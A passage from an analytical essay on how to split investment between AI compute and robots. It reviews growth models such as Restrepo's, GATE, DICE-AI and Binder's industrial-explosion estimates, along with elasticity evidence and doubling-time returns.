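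This works only if compute can do physical work by itself. Restrepo acknowledges this and says that, where appropriate, "compute" should mean a bundle of computing power and energy that does both kinds of work, with computer systems controlling whatever machines they need. With that definition, his growth rate is that of everything machines need to work, including robots. In the two-input model, too, output doubles if chips and robots both double, even when σ is 0.5.

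His result therefore differs from Kording and Marinescu's mainly because he allows physical capacity to grow at a different rate. Suppose effective compute grows by 50% a year and robot capital by 10%. If σ is below 1, output growth eventually slows to 10%, the growth rate of robot capital, and would do so even if compute grew faster. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, output grows by 28% a year. If σ is above 1, output growth approaches 50%.

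Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model doesn't cover what to build, but it does cover how to divide compute between production and scientific research. Research makes all later production more efficient, so in the long run the economy grows faster than compute. If ideas become harder to find at a rate set by an exponent β of 3 (an illustrative value) and society doesn't discount the future, a quarter of compute should go to research, and the economy grows a third faster than compute. The best share for research starts higher and declines. The two-input model leaves out this reason to value chips early on.

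He also distinguishes between two cases, since automation could be limited by compute or by algorithms. In the first case, firms automate each task when they have enough chips to spare, and the value of an additional chip falls steadily. In the second, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. The value of a chip can then jump when a new kind of work becomes possible, much as in Korinek and Suh's example of a sudden advance.

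Restrepo's conclusion about growth changes little if physical work needs far more compute than cognitive work, as long as the amount is finite. The difference could delay the automation of physical work, however. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* estimates that cognitive work will be automated in about 11.5 years and physical work in about 92. These dates deserve no weight because they assume that the whole world can perform 10^22 operations a year, while a single modern AI chip can perform about 10^15 a second at its peak, or 3 × 10^22 a year. The paper's introduction gives the same figure of 10^22 in a unit that normally means operations per second. If the figure is per second, the world already has more than enough compute for the cognitive work, and the estimate for physical work falls from 92 years to about 6. With Restrepo's estimate of 10^21 operations a second, it falls to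 about 17 years. The example also covers the work of only about 500,000 full-time workers.

### Weak links and the income of computers

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed historical argument that σ is below 1. It models output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or by capital, and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so the slowest tasks strongly limit output. If machines did 90% of equally important tasks infinitely well and the other 10% stayed as they were, output would rise only tenfold.

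They then use this structure to explain past growth. In the US private business sector, they find that machines' productivity at the tasks they did grew at least five percentage points a year faster than people's. The economy benefited from this because it kept moving tasks from people to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, essentially all the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, even with the same improvement in machines, because the tasks still done by people would have held back output.

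When Jones and Tonetti extend the model into the future, growth accelerates slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. Growth over the next 75 years looks similar whether machines eventually do every task or people keep a few forever.

These forecasts are less solid than the historical argument. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as very preliminary. They estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT what fraction of tasks machines did in different years, and they call this the weak link in their results. The forecasts also depend on past rates of automation, which may be a poor guide to an economy that can build capable robots in large numbers. The model does not divide capital into chips and robots, since any unit of capital can do any automated task.

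Their evidence on computers is more useful for choosing between investments. Computers' share of income in the US private business sector rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper. The two-input model predicts a falling share when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and investors keep the stocks at the switch point, a tenfold improvement in e lowers compute's share of machine income from 56% to 29%.

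The decline is consistent with σ below 1, but other things could have caused it. Here σ is the elasticity between computers and everything else in the economy, which is mostly human labour rather than robots. The share also rose in the 1990s, when firms were finding new uses for computers, and AI may be creating new uses on a larger scale. Jones and Tonetti took the figures from data published in 2024, before the largest investments in AI data centres.

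### How easily thinking can replace physical work

Kording and Marinescu lack a direct measurement of σ between cognitive and physical work, so they borrow a value of 0.6 from research on capital and labour in US manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The value comes from Oberfield and Raval, who estimated an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti cite the same research, along with Young's more recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 and surveys with a median of about 0.5.

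Estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers are only a loose guide to substitution between chips and robots, because workers supply physical work as well as thinking. A firm that replaces an assembly-line worker with a welding robot is largely replacing one kind of physical work with another. The estimates therefore mix substitution between thinking and physical work with substitution within physical work, so they could be too high or too low for this purpose.

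They also describe firms that can change their methods. Jones and Tonetti point out that firms also automate more tasks when capital becomes cheaper, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. They conclude that the elasticity among tasks is 0.5 or lower. If the same reasoning applies to chips and robots, σ would be lowest over a year or two, while factories and supply chains are fixed, and higher over a decade. A haulage firm with better planning software can load its lorries more fully this year. Over ten years, it might move its warehouses and need fewer lorries, though it would still need some to carry the goods.

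The evidence that Kording and Marinescu take from the pandemic's sudden shift to remote work is suggestive at best, and not enough for a better estimate of the elasticity. About 60% of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, which indicates how large the intelligence sector is but not how well its output can replace physical output. School districts that taught remotely had significantly worse results than others, so remote lessons are a poor substitute for in-person ones. But calculating an elasticity requires knowing how much more remote service people choose when its price falls relative to the in-person version. During lockdowns, governments made much of that choice for them, and in many cases the relative price hardly changed.

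Even where people could choose, remote workers depended on other people's physical work, such as delivering food and keeping the electricity on. A household that swapped restaurant meals for video calls and home delivery might appear to have replaced physical services with digital ones, when it had partly moved the physical work from waiters to drivers. An estimate based on household spending could therefore overstate σ for the economy as a whole.

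Technology can also change σ. Streaming removed the need to press and ship discs, and a video call can replace a flight. Kording and Marinescu allow that progress may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, which would make intelligence saturate later or not at all. This has clear limits for an industrial buildout, where the desired output is physical. A better design may reduce the amount of steel a bridge needs, but it can't eliminate the need for material.

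In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an opinion article about their model, Körding and Marinescu write that everything in the model depends on this elasticity and that economists should be measuring it. The division of investment between compute and robots also depends on it. Suppose AI becomes a hundred times as efficient, with equal weights and the required returns used above. At the switch point, for every $100 of robots, the economy should have about $12 of compute capital if σ is 0.6, $40 if σ is 0.9 (the highest value below 1 that they try), and $235 if σ is 1.33 (the value they use to illustrate easy substitution).

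Most of the indirect evidence favours an elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical work below 1, as does common sense, since thinking can't replace physical work such as pouring concrete. This implies shifting capital towards robots as AI improves, and I trust that direction more than any particular ratio. Models that use one elasticity for all work can't be used to determine this value. *GATE*, for example, places cognitive and physical tasks in a single list.

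## Simulations that choose the best investment path

The formulas so far either compare returns at one moment or keep the split of investment constant. A planner who expects AI to improve has to choose every year's spending together, because chips that earn little this year may bring forward the date when AI can do most work. These problems are usually too complicated to solve by hand, so researchers build a simulated economy and have a computer search for the spending plan that leaves people best off.

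*GATE* treats the world as a single economy. In each simulated year, a social planner divides output among consumption, compute hardware, research on better hardware, research on better software, and non-compute capital, nearly all of which is conventional capital. The planner also divides the available compute between training new AI models and running existing ones.

### From spending to output

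The planner values consumption next year about 5% less than consumption this year, and values an extra dollar less when people are richer. With the default settings, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to a person whose consumption has doubled.

World output follows the formula

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is non-compute capital, A is a constant, and T is the total amount of work. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but the defaults leave it out. The model combines T from a long list of tasks:

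T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the number of workers on task i, including "digital workers", which are running copies of an AI model. A digital worker can fully replace a person in any task AI can do. ρ defaults to −0.65, which means an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between any two tasks. The tasks with the fewest workers therefore limit output.

Two update rules carry the stocks of compute and other capital from one year to the next:

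yearly change in Q = H × (dollars of hardware installed) − 0.30 × Q

yearly change in K = (dollars of capital installed) − 0.065 × K

Q is the number of operations a year that the world's AI hardware can perform, and H is the number that one dollar of new hardware adds, initially 10^18. The last term in each rule is depreciation. The 30% rate for compute is meant to include obsolescence, but the estimate comes only from graphics chip failures in one supercomputer between 2012 and 2019.

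Effective compute is Q × S, where S is software efficiency. Better software raises the effective compute of every chip already in use, but the planner benefits from better hardware only by buying new chips. The planner therefore has a reason to delay buying chips if it expects hardware to improve, whereas expected software progress makes chips bought today more useful later.

Spending on research raises the growth of H and S, with strongly diminishing returns. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%, because the default exponent on spending is 0.14. (The paper's appendix gives inconsistent values for a few defaults, including this exponent, which its table lists as 0.0625 for software.) Progress also gets harder as ideas run out, so once software is ten times as efficient, the same budget produces less than half the growth.

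### From training compute to automated tasks

Training determines which tasks AI can do. The model orders tasks from easiest to hardest and assumes that AI can already do 10% of them. Between a lower and an upper threshold of training compute, the automated share f rises with the logarithm of compute C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C_low) / (log C_high − log C_low)

The default for C_high, the amount of training needed to automate all tasks, is 10^36.5 effective operations, and C_low is about 10^30.6. Between the two, each tenfold increase in training automates about another 15% of all tasks.

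The largest training run at the start uses 5 × 10^25 operations. Running a model for longer can make up for some missing training, up to a factor of about 300 with the default settings. Even so, the largest run has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any new tasks, and extra training compute adds nothing to output until then.

To find the best plan, the program starts with a guess for how the planner divides output and compute each year, simulates the result, and changes the guess in whichever direction raises welfare. It repeats this until further changes barely raise welfare. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the search can go wrong for some settings, and describes the numerical results as much less reliable than the general patterns.

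### Why the planner spends before AI earns much

The planner is willing to wait because most of the gains come late. Suppose there are unlimited digital workers for the automated tasks, all people move to the remaining tasks, and K stays the same. By the model's formulas, output is then (1 − f)^(−1.65) times what it would be without automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Highest possible output (no automation = 1) |
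|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.1 |
| 70% | 7.3 |
| 90% | 45 |

Raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% increases this limit by half, while raising it from 70% to 90% increases the limit sixfold. The last tasks are the most valuable to automate because the amount of work people can do in them would otherwise limit the whole economy's output. But training compute has to grow through all the earlier levels first, so a planner who values the later gains starts paying for them long before they arrive.

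In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) justify large early spending by pointing out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Suppose spending $25 trillion now brought full automation forward by one year, and the extra year of automated work was worth $50 trillion ten years from now. Discounted at 5% a year, that gain would be worth about $31 trillion today.

That simple calculation ignores that people would be richer by then. If consumption per person grew by 10% a year, the planner would discount the gain at 19.5% a year (5% plus 1.45 times the growth rate), and it would be worth only about $8 trillion. If the value of the automated work also grew by 10% a year, the gain would be worth about $22 trillion. Whether $25 trillion is worth spending therefore depends on how much output grows and how soon automation arrives, and the simulation is optimistic about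 both.

### How adjustment costs shape the split

With adjustment costs, installing I dollars' worth of non-compute capital in a year costs

I + a × I² / (2K)

where a is a cost parameter measured in years. For illustration, suppose a is 2 years and the planner installs capital worth 20% of the existing stock. The average installed dollar then costs $1.20. The marginal one costs $1.40, because going faster also raises the cost of everything else installed that year. The planner should go that fast only if another dollar's worth of capital will bring at least $1.40 in benefits.

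The defaults in Appendix D of *GATE* are gentler than this for non-compute capital and much harsher for compute. For non-compute capital, a is 1 year. For compute, a is 2 years, and costs rise with the fourth power of the pace instead of the square. If x is new hardware as a share of existing hardware, the average cost of an installed dollar of compute is

((1 + a × x)^4 − 1) / (4 × a × x)

and the marginal cost is (1 + a × x)^3.

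| Added in one year, as a share of existing stock | Non-compute capital: average cost | Non-compute capital: marginal cost | Compute: average cost | Compute: marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.10 | $1.34 | $1.73 |
| 20% | $1.10 | $1.20 | $1.78 | $2.74 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $1.30 | $2.31 | $4.10 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $1.50 | $3.75 | $8.00 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $27.00 |

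Because 30% of compute wears out each year, its marginal cost is $4.10 even when the stock is only held constant. If both stocks grow by 20%, a dollar's worth of compute has to bring 2.3 times as much benefit as a dollar's worth of other capital. Adjustment costs therefore push investment away from compute at any given moment.

They also push it earlier. Suppose the planner wants 44% more compute in two years and nothing wears out. For every $100 of existing hardware, adding 20% each year costs $78 in total, while adding all 44% in the second year costs $144. A planner that will need much more compute later therefore starts building now, even if it has little use for the first chips yet.

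When budgets are very large, extra spending buys relatively little extra hardware. The simulation starts with compute spending of $200 billion a year and enough hardware to run 10^28 operations a year. From there, raising hardware spending a hundredfold, to $20 trillion, would buy only about four times as much new compute in the first year, because each unit would cost about 25 times as much. At that scale, most of the money would go toward getting the hardware quickly.

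The evidence behind these costs is thin. Epoch AI's researchers based the 1-year parameter on studies of ordinary capital, including one of the British economy between 1970 and 2000 that found values of about 1 to 3. They had no comparable estimate for compute, so they based the 2-year parameter on how long chip plants take to build and chose the exponent of 4 by judgement from a range of 3 to 5. The marginal cost of expanding compute by 50% in a year would be $4 with an exponent of 3 and $16 with an exponent of 5.

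The appendix also misstates the effect of its own formula. It says that when a is 1 year, an economy that spends an amount equal to its capital stock on new capital in a year loses about 70% of that spending to adjustment costs, but the formula gives 27%.

### What the planner chooses

The March 2025 announcement of *GATE* reported that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level then. With the default settings, the planner immediately put 20% of output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development as a whole. The announcement called this unrealistic. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho estimated the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output.

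Much of this money comes from conventional capital, before AI produces much. Under the default settings, the world starts with $450 trillion of non-compute capital and $110 trillion of yearly output, and replacing what wears out takes about $29 trillion a year. If AI took $25 trillion of that, non-compute capital would shrink by 5.6% in the first year, and output would fall by about 2%. That loss is small compared with what the planner gains from earlier automation.

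Non-compute capital also starts with a low return. Another dollar of it adds 8.6 cents a year to output, but it would have to add 11.5 cents to be worth replacing, even without economic growth. Of that, 6.5 cents covers wear and 5 cents covers the planner's impatience. The planner would therefore let it run down somewhat even if AI didn't exist, so AI explains only part of the early fall in conventional investment.

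The paper doesn't discuss how far conventional investment recovers later. In its formulas, conventional capital earns 35% of output however much work AI does, so its return rises as AI raises output. Fast growth also raises the return the planner requires, because future people will be much richer. If consumption grows steadily by 20% a year, a dollar of conventional capital has to earn about 40 cents a year, before adjustment costs.

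At that growth rate, the best amount of conventional capital is about 0.9 times yearly output, compared with 4.1 times at the start. But the stock has to grow by 20% a year, which takes between a fifth and a quarter of output. Conventional investment therefore falls at first and later returns to nearly its old share of a much larger economy, because buildings and equipment become worth buying again once there are enough digital workers to use them.

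### Research spillovers and uncertainty

Potlogea and Ho tested whether less favourable assumptions would lower the $25 trillion figure. They first had the planner undervalue research by counting each dollar of it as 10 cents, but initial AI investment barely changed.

This is probably because the model's formula divides research spending by 10 before applying the exponent of 0.14, so the planner expects progress to be only 28% slower. The setting also doesn't change the value of chips and training. Competitors can often imitate a trained model too, and a version that included this might reduce AI investment much more.

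Uncertainty about how many tasks AI could do had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could do all of them. The planner learned which was true only after AI reached the 30% level, which takes about 20 times as much training compute as the first newly automated task. Together with the research setting, this uncertainty reduced initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion a year.

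This uncertainty is mild, because the planner still knows exactly how much compute each task needs, up to the point where automation might stop. The modellers are far less certain, since they allow the compute needed for full automation to be anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. An investor who shares that uncertainty can't tell whether $25 trillion would bring full automation close or make hardly any difference.

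### Why firms spend so much less

The planner's $25 trillion is 125 times the $200 billion a year that the simulation starts from. Potlogea and Ho consider their result at least some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. They add that the harms of AI development must also be considered, and that these could make a lower level of investment better for society.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons why firms might hold back. Investors may expect regulation to slow adoption, or governments to tax unusually high profits. Investors also don't know what it will cost to automate physical tasks that need robots, and they may copy each other's caution. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that they can't identify the main reason, and that investors may have noticed something important that the model leaves out.

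Having a planner make the decisions doesn't by itself explain the gap, so low spending needs a more specific explanation. In perfect markets without research spillovers, competing firms would invest as much as the planner, and a race to win customers from rivals could make them invest more.

Critics think the model is wrong about the technology and leaves out too many obstacles. Its default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of that at about one in a thousand before discussing the model in detail. Fradkin argued that housing, clinical trials and other slow processes couldn't expand fast enough. Benzell added that average output would have to jump across the whole economy, including among people who mine ore by hand.

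Benzell and Fradkin also object to the curve that turns compute into automated tasks, which they consider largely arbitrary. So much depends on this curve that the rest of the model can't make up for a bad one. They question using a single elasticity for every pair of tasks, such as trimming hedges and driving buses. The elasticity also stays constant over time, although the relationship between people and AI will probably change. An AI system that helps an engineer today might later supervise or replace her.

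Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work, and the market power of AI firms. They also mention omissions that make its results too conservative. In the model, AI doesn't speed up research outside computing, and it can't rapidly improve its own software unless the whole economy grows absurdly fast.

The estimated growth effects are less sensitive to obstacles than one might expect. With the research setting, uncertainty, and workers who can't change tasks, output still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. But each setting changes only one assumption within the same structure, and none makes automated work wait for a new warehouse, a permit or a robot.

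The critics have the stronger case on the $25 trillion investment figure. The same simulation produces 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Anyone who rejects the growth figure has little reason to trust the investment figure, since the planner spends so much because it expects automation to pay off quickly. The more general point, that it can be worth building compute before it earns much, doesn't depend on those dates.

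### Digital workers without robot bodies

The most serious limitation of *GATE* for choosing between chips and robots is that it has no stock of robots. Manual and cognitive tasks share a single list, so a digital worker needs only compute for any task that AI can do, whether translating a contract or laying bricks. The planner therefore compares compute with conventional capital and never has to decide when to start buying robots.

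The paper acknowledges that separating physical tasks from other tasks would probably matter a lot, because AI has progressed more slowly in physical work. The model leaves out the distinction because including it would make the model harder to compute and require too much guesswork. The researchers know of no good measurements of how much physical tasks are worth relative to other tasks, or of how robots turn inputs into output.

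The omission matters more as compute gets cheaper. By default, a digital worker for the hardest task needs 10^24 effective operations a year, or about $1 million of hardware at the starting price. If hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times, this would fall to $100. If the task were physical and the worker also needed a $20,000 robot, the robot would cost 200 times as much as the chips, but the simulation leaves out that cost.

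This makes automating physical work look too cheap, and probably makes compute look too valuable. If digital workers needed robots to do physical work, training a model to lay bricks would earn little until the robots were built. The planner would have less reason to invest in compute early. If robot factories were slow to expand, the planner would also have to start building robots before the software was ready.

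The later recovery in conventional investment in the model pays for more buildings and equipment for existing workers, both human and digital, so it isn't a switch to physical automation. To predict when investment would switch to robots, the model would need at least a separate stock of robots, a cost for expanding it, and a set of tasks that compute can't do alone.

### A climate model with separate AI capital

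In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) study how AI affects emissions. They built their simulation, DICE-AI, by adding AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. A social planner again chooses how to invest, dividing money between AI capital and general capital, which includes all other machines and buildings. Once invested, a dollar can't move from one kind of capital to the other.

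AI capital, together with a fixed share of the workforce, produces AI services. General capital K and the other workers L produce final output:

Y = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

AI services raise output by speeding up the growth of A, the economy's overall productivity. They also raise output by increasing γ, the share of income that goes to capital, as machines take over tasks from people.

The optimal share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises because these two effects occur at different times. Productivity gains come mainly from research, and ideas become harder to find as productivity rises, so the same amount of AI services adds less and less to growth. If this were AI's only effect, the optimal share would start high and decline.

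The benefits of automation arrive more gradually, mostly in the middle and later part of the century, because AI services have to accumulate before machines take over much of the work. A higher γ also becomes more valuable over time as capital per worker grows. If AI only automated tasks, the best share of investment to put into AI would therefore generally rise. When AI's effect on research is included too, the share depends mainly on declining research returns at first and on automation later.

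Ye and colleagues run the model under two assumptions about AI. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and communications technology did. The best share of output to invest in AI is then about 2% in 2050 and 3.3% in 2100 if climate policy stays weak. In the second, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and the share in 2100 is 5.1%. Limiting warming to 2°C raises that share to 12.7%, because climate damage would otherwise reduce the future return on AI capital.

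Early spending in the second view is close to Potlogea and Ho's figure. Ye and colleagues report that the best plan for 2025 includes about $40 billion for cutting emissions, or 0.2 cents per dollar of AI investment. This implies AI investment of roughly $20 trillion (between $14 trillion and $30 trillion, allowing for rounding). If AI is more like earlier computers, the same calculation gives between $2 trillion and $9 trillion.

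In both simulations, the best plan is therefore to spend tens of trillions of dollars at once if AI is going to transform the economy. This is weaker support for such spending than it seems, because both planners know in advance that the transformation will happen. Ye and colleagues chose the size of AI's economic effect by analogy with past industrial revolutions, because there is little direct evidence. Their other scenario shows how much the best level of investment falls when the planner expects less from AI.

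In the industrial-revolution case, AI also initially draws so much investment away from the rest of the economy that general capital wears out faster than the planner replaces it. *GATE* has the same early shift, but its planner spends early to reach valuable automation sooner, while the planner in DICE-AI does so mainly because the easiest discoveries come first.

DICE-AI makes simplifying assumptions that favour early AI investment. In the model, AI capital and general capital wear out at the same rate, chips don't become cheaper, and building quickly costs nothing extra. In practice, a dollar of compute has to earn considerably more than a dollar of most other capital, as the earlier comparison of ownership costs showed. Including these costs would probably lower the best share for AI and spread the early spending over more years.

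The model also can't show when to buy robots. Ye and colleagues describe the rising capital share as machinery and robotics gradually replacing manual labour, but the model counts robots in the same capital stock as offices and roads. Its results would therefore be the same if the planner spent the office budget on robots instead.

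## Estimates of how fast robots and factories could reproduce

An investor choosing between chips and robots needs to know what robots would earn, but neither *GATE* nor DICE-AI includes a separate figure for this. One way to estimate it is to calculate how long machines would take to double their own number. If they can do all the work this requires, their doubling time is equivalent to a rate of return.

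### From doubling time to return

Suppose $100 million worth of robots, factories and power plants make only more of the same things, and replace whatever wears out. If the owner has $200 million worth after a year, at unchanged prices, the return is 100%. If doubling takes five years, the return is about 15% a year, because 15% compounded for five years doubles the original amount. For a doubling time of T years,

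yearly return = 2^(1/T) − 1

| Doubling time | Yearly return |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% |
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 5 years | 15% |
| 10 years | 7% |

These returns account for wear, since the machines replace worn-out equipment before they add to the stock, but not for falling prices. If robots become 10% cheaper each year, as in the earlier example, an owner whose machines double in a year ends it 80% richer instead of 100%. If other investments return 10% a year, those machines have to double within about three and a half years to be worth buying.

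A doubling time can be converted into a rate of return only if the machines' own output pays for the growth. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, reports that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. But people built those robots, and income from other activities paid for them, so the six-year doubling doesn't imply a return of 12%. The return also applies to the whole set of machines, including the buildings and power plants, not to the robots alone.

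### An estimate from US industrial accounts

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year using current US production methods and no new science. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek, who find that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. Binder explains the calculation in a series of technical posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*.

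His main source is the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other. He can use 398 of the industries they cover. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He adds public roads, water systems and power plants, which raises the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

An industry's output can go into materials that other industries use up, replacements for worn-out capital, or new capital. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

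x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the materials used up, D the yearly replacements and B the capital that has to be in place. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with a positive amount of everything, and its g is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which a dollar of yearly output requires a dollar of capital, uses up 35 cents of materials and wears out 9 cents of capital. If the remaining 56 cents all buys new capital, the capital stock grows at a rate of 56% a year. Compounded continuously, that is 75% growth over a full year and a doubling time of 1.2 years. The inputs are illustrative, but 56% is also Binder's result for US industry at its current operating hours. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of output and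 because additional factories would have no workers.

Binder also ran a less detailed calculation for 18 rich countries, assuming labour is free. The doubling times range from 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable.

### How much of the money goes to robots and chips

The calculation treats robots and compute as two extra industries that supply labour. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly around the clock, so it does the work of about four people. A server, including its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and can do the thinking of about 130 workers, if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is right. Replacing one manual worker therefore takes about $7,500 of robots and $3,300 of compute, while replacing an office worker takes only the compute.

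Physical work thus needs about $2.30 of robots for every dollar of compute. This ratio doesn't change with prices because Binder's main calculation sets the elasticity of substitution to zero, which means extra chips would add no output without matching robots and factories.

Robots and chips are a small part of this economy, and most investment goes to conventional capital. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

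The first machines would earn far more than 75% a year. At a wage of $30 an hour, Binder calculates that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks. He estimates that a server would do so in about one week, though his figures imply two to three. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, these returns would last only until the shortage of workers ended, and most new investment would then go into factories.

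### What moves the result most

The table shows Binder's doubling times as he adds costs one at a time. "Emergency hours" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Costs included so far | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week | Yearly return at emergency hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months | 134% |
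| Robots and compute | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months | 101% |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months | 80% |

People would also consume some of the output. By one of Binder's estimates, this would lengthen the doubling time at emergency hours to 2.2 years. Consumption wouldn't reduce what a machine earns, just as a farmer who eats half the harvest gets the same yield per acre.

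Operating hours make the largest difference in the table. The cost of labour matters more than Binder suggests in his essay, where he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth. In his series, he reports that at current hours this increase would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, which cuts the return from 75% to 39%.

Energy could matter just as much. If the economy gave up all fossil fuels, the return at emergency hours would fall from 120% to about 65% with nuclear power, or 57% with solar power and four hours of battery storage. Both figures use costs projected for 2030 and leave out construction delays. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* that four hours of storage is far too little, and Binder agreed.

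Construction delays reduce growth more when growth is fast. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, an economy that would grow at rate a without delays instead grows at the rate g that satisfies g = a × e^(−gd), where d is the number of years new capital takes to start producing. A two-year delay would lower 10% growth to 8.4%, and 80% growth to 38%.

Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for structures. He counts only about half the construction time as delay, because builders buy materials gradually. With a two-year delay for structures and none for equipment, the doubling time at emergency hours would be 1.4 years instead of 0.9.

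Depreciation has a smaller effect. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and structures 2% to 4%. In the official data, a machine wears out at the same rate no matter how many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency hours and 9 points lower if plants never stopped. The official rates also include obsolescence, which wouldn't occur in an economy without technical progress, so they may overstate wear.

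The estimate is probably too cautious because it assumes that production methods never change. In Binder's model, robots and chips do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage. Firms would then have reason to return to methods that use more labour and less equipment, and to buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner. They could also do without offices. With changes like these, Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months. That range is much less certain, because he takes estimates of how firms trade equipment for labour after small wage changes and applies them to a fall of more than 90%.

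Even the slower estimates would raise the amount chips have to earn. In the earlier example, a dollar of compute had to earn 50 cents a year, of which 10 cents was the return available elsewhere. If self-reproducing factories returned 80% a year, that dollar of compute would have to earn $1.20 a year.

### The first few years

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models how the United States could reach that mix if a planner chose which industries to expand while holding consumption at its present level. In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Power generation is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital. If half of output goes to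 investment and new capital takes half a year to start producing, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't speed this up, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Extra money would mostly raise prices. Binder expects investors to bid up the cost of machinery and construction workers at first. Suppose an investor buys robots at 50% above their normal price, and within a year the robots double in number and the price returns to normal. The investor earns 33%, although the doubling time implies 100%.

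Compounding partly makes up for a small initial investment. In a simplified model, investing 13% of national output in an automated sector doubles the economy's total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

### Three stages of an industrial buildout

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by a rougher method. They imagine humanoid robots that reproduce without human help and build their factories from scratch, using current physical technology and plenty of AI. They estimate the doubling time in two ways, and put it on the order of a year in their main text and a few years in their appendix. That gap matters to an investor because doubling in one year is an annual return of 100%, while doubling in three years is 26%.

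They expect doubling times to be towards the short end, because people would help and existing factories could switch to making robots. They also point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Those products grew with outside money and human labour, so their growth is evidence of how fast factories can expand but not of what they earn.

Davidson and Hadshar describe a buildout in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which requires no new machines. Fully autonomous robot factories then replace those workers. In the last stage, nanotechnology lets very small machines build things, and doubling might take only days or weeks. They base this estimate partly on biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days. They also extend learning curves over a billionfold increase in robots, which gives doubling times from a few days to less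 than a second, a range too wide to be useful for an investment decision.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how growth accelerates in the second stage is more relevant. They expect the cost of robots to halve, and the growth rate to double, after one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on how costs have fallen with experience in other industries. Binder's results suggest that cheaper robots would have a much weaker effect. In his model, making robots and compute free raises the growth rate only from 56% to 61% at current hours. The growth rate would double only if machine tools, buildings and power plants became cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of capital might improve more slowly and limit overall growth.

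Falling robot prices also reduce the value of existing robots. If the number of robots doubles every year and their price halves every three doublings, the price falls by 21% a year. The owner's annual return is then 59% instead of 100%.

### How better-directed workers compete with robots

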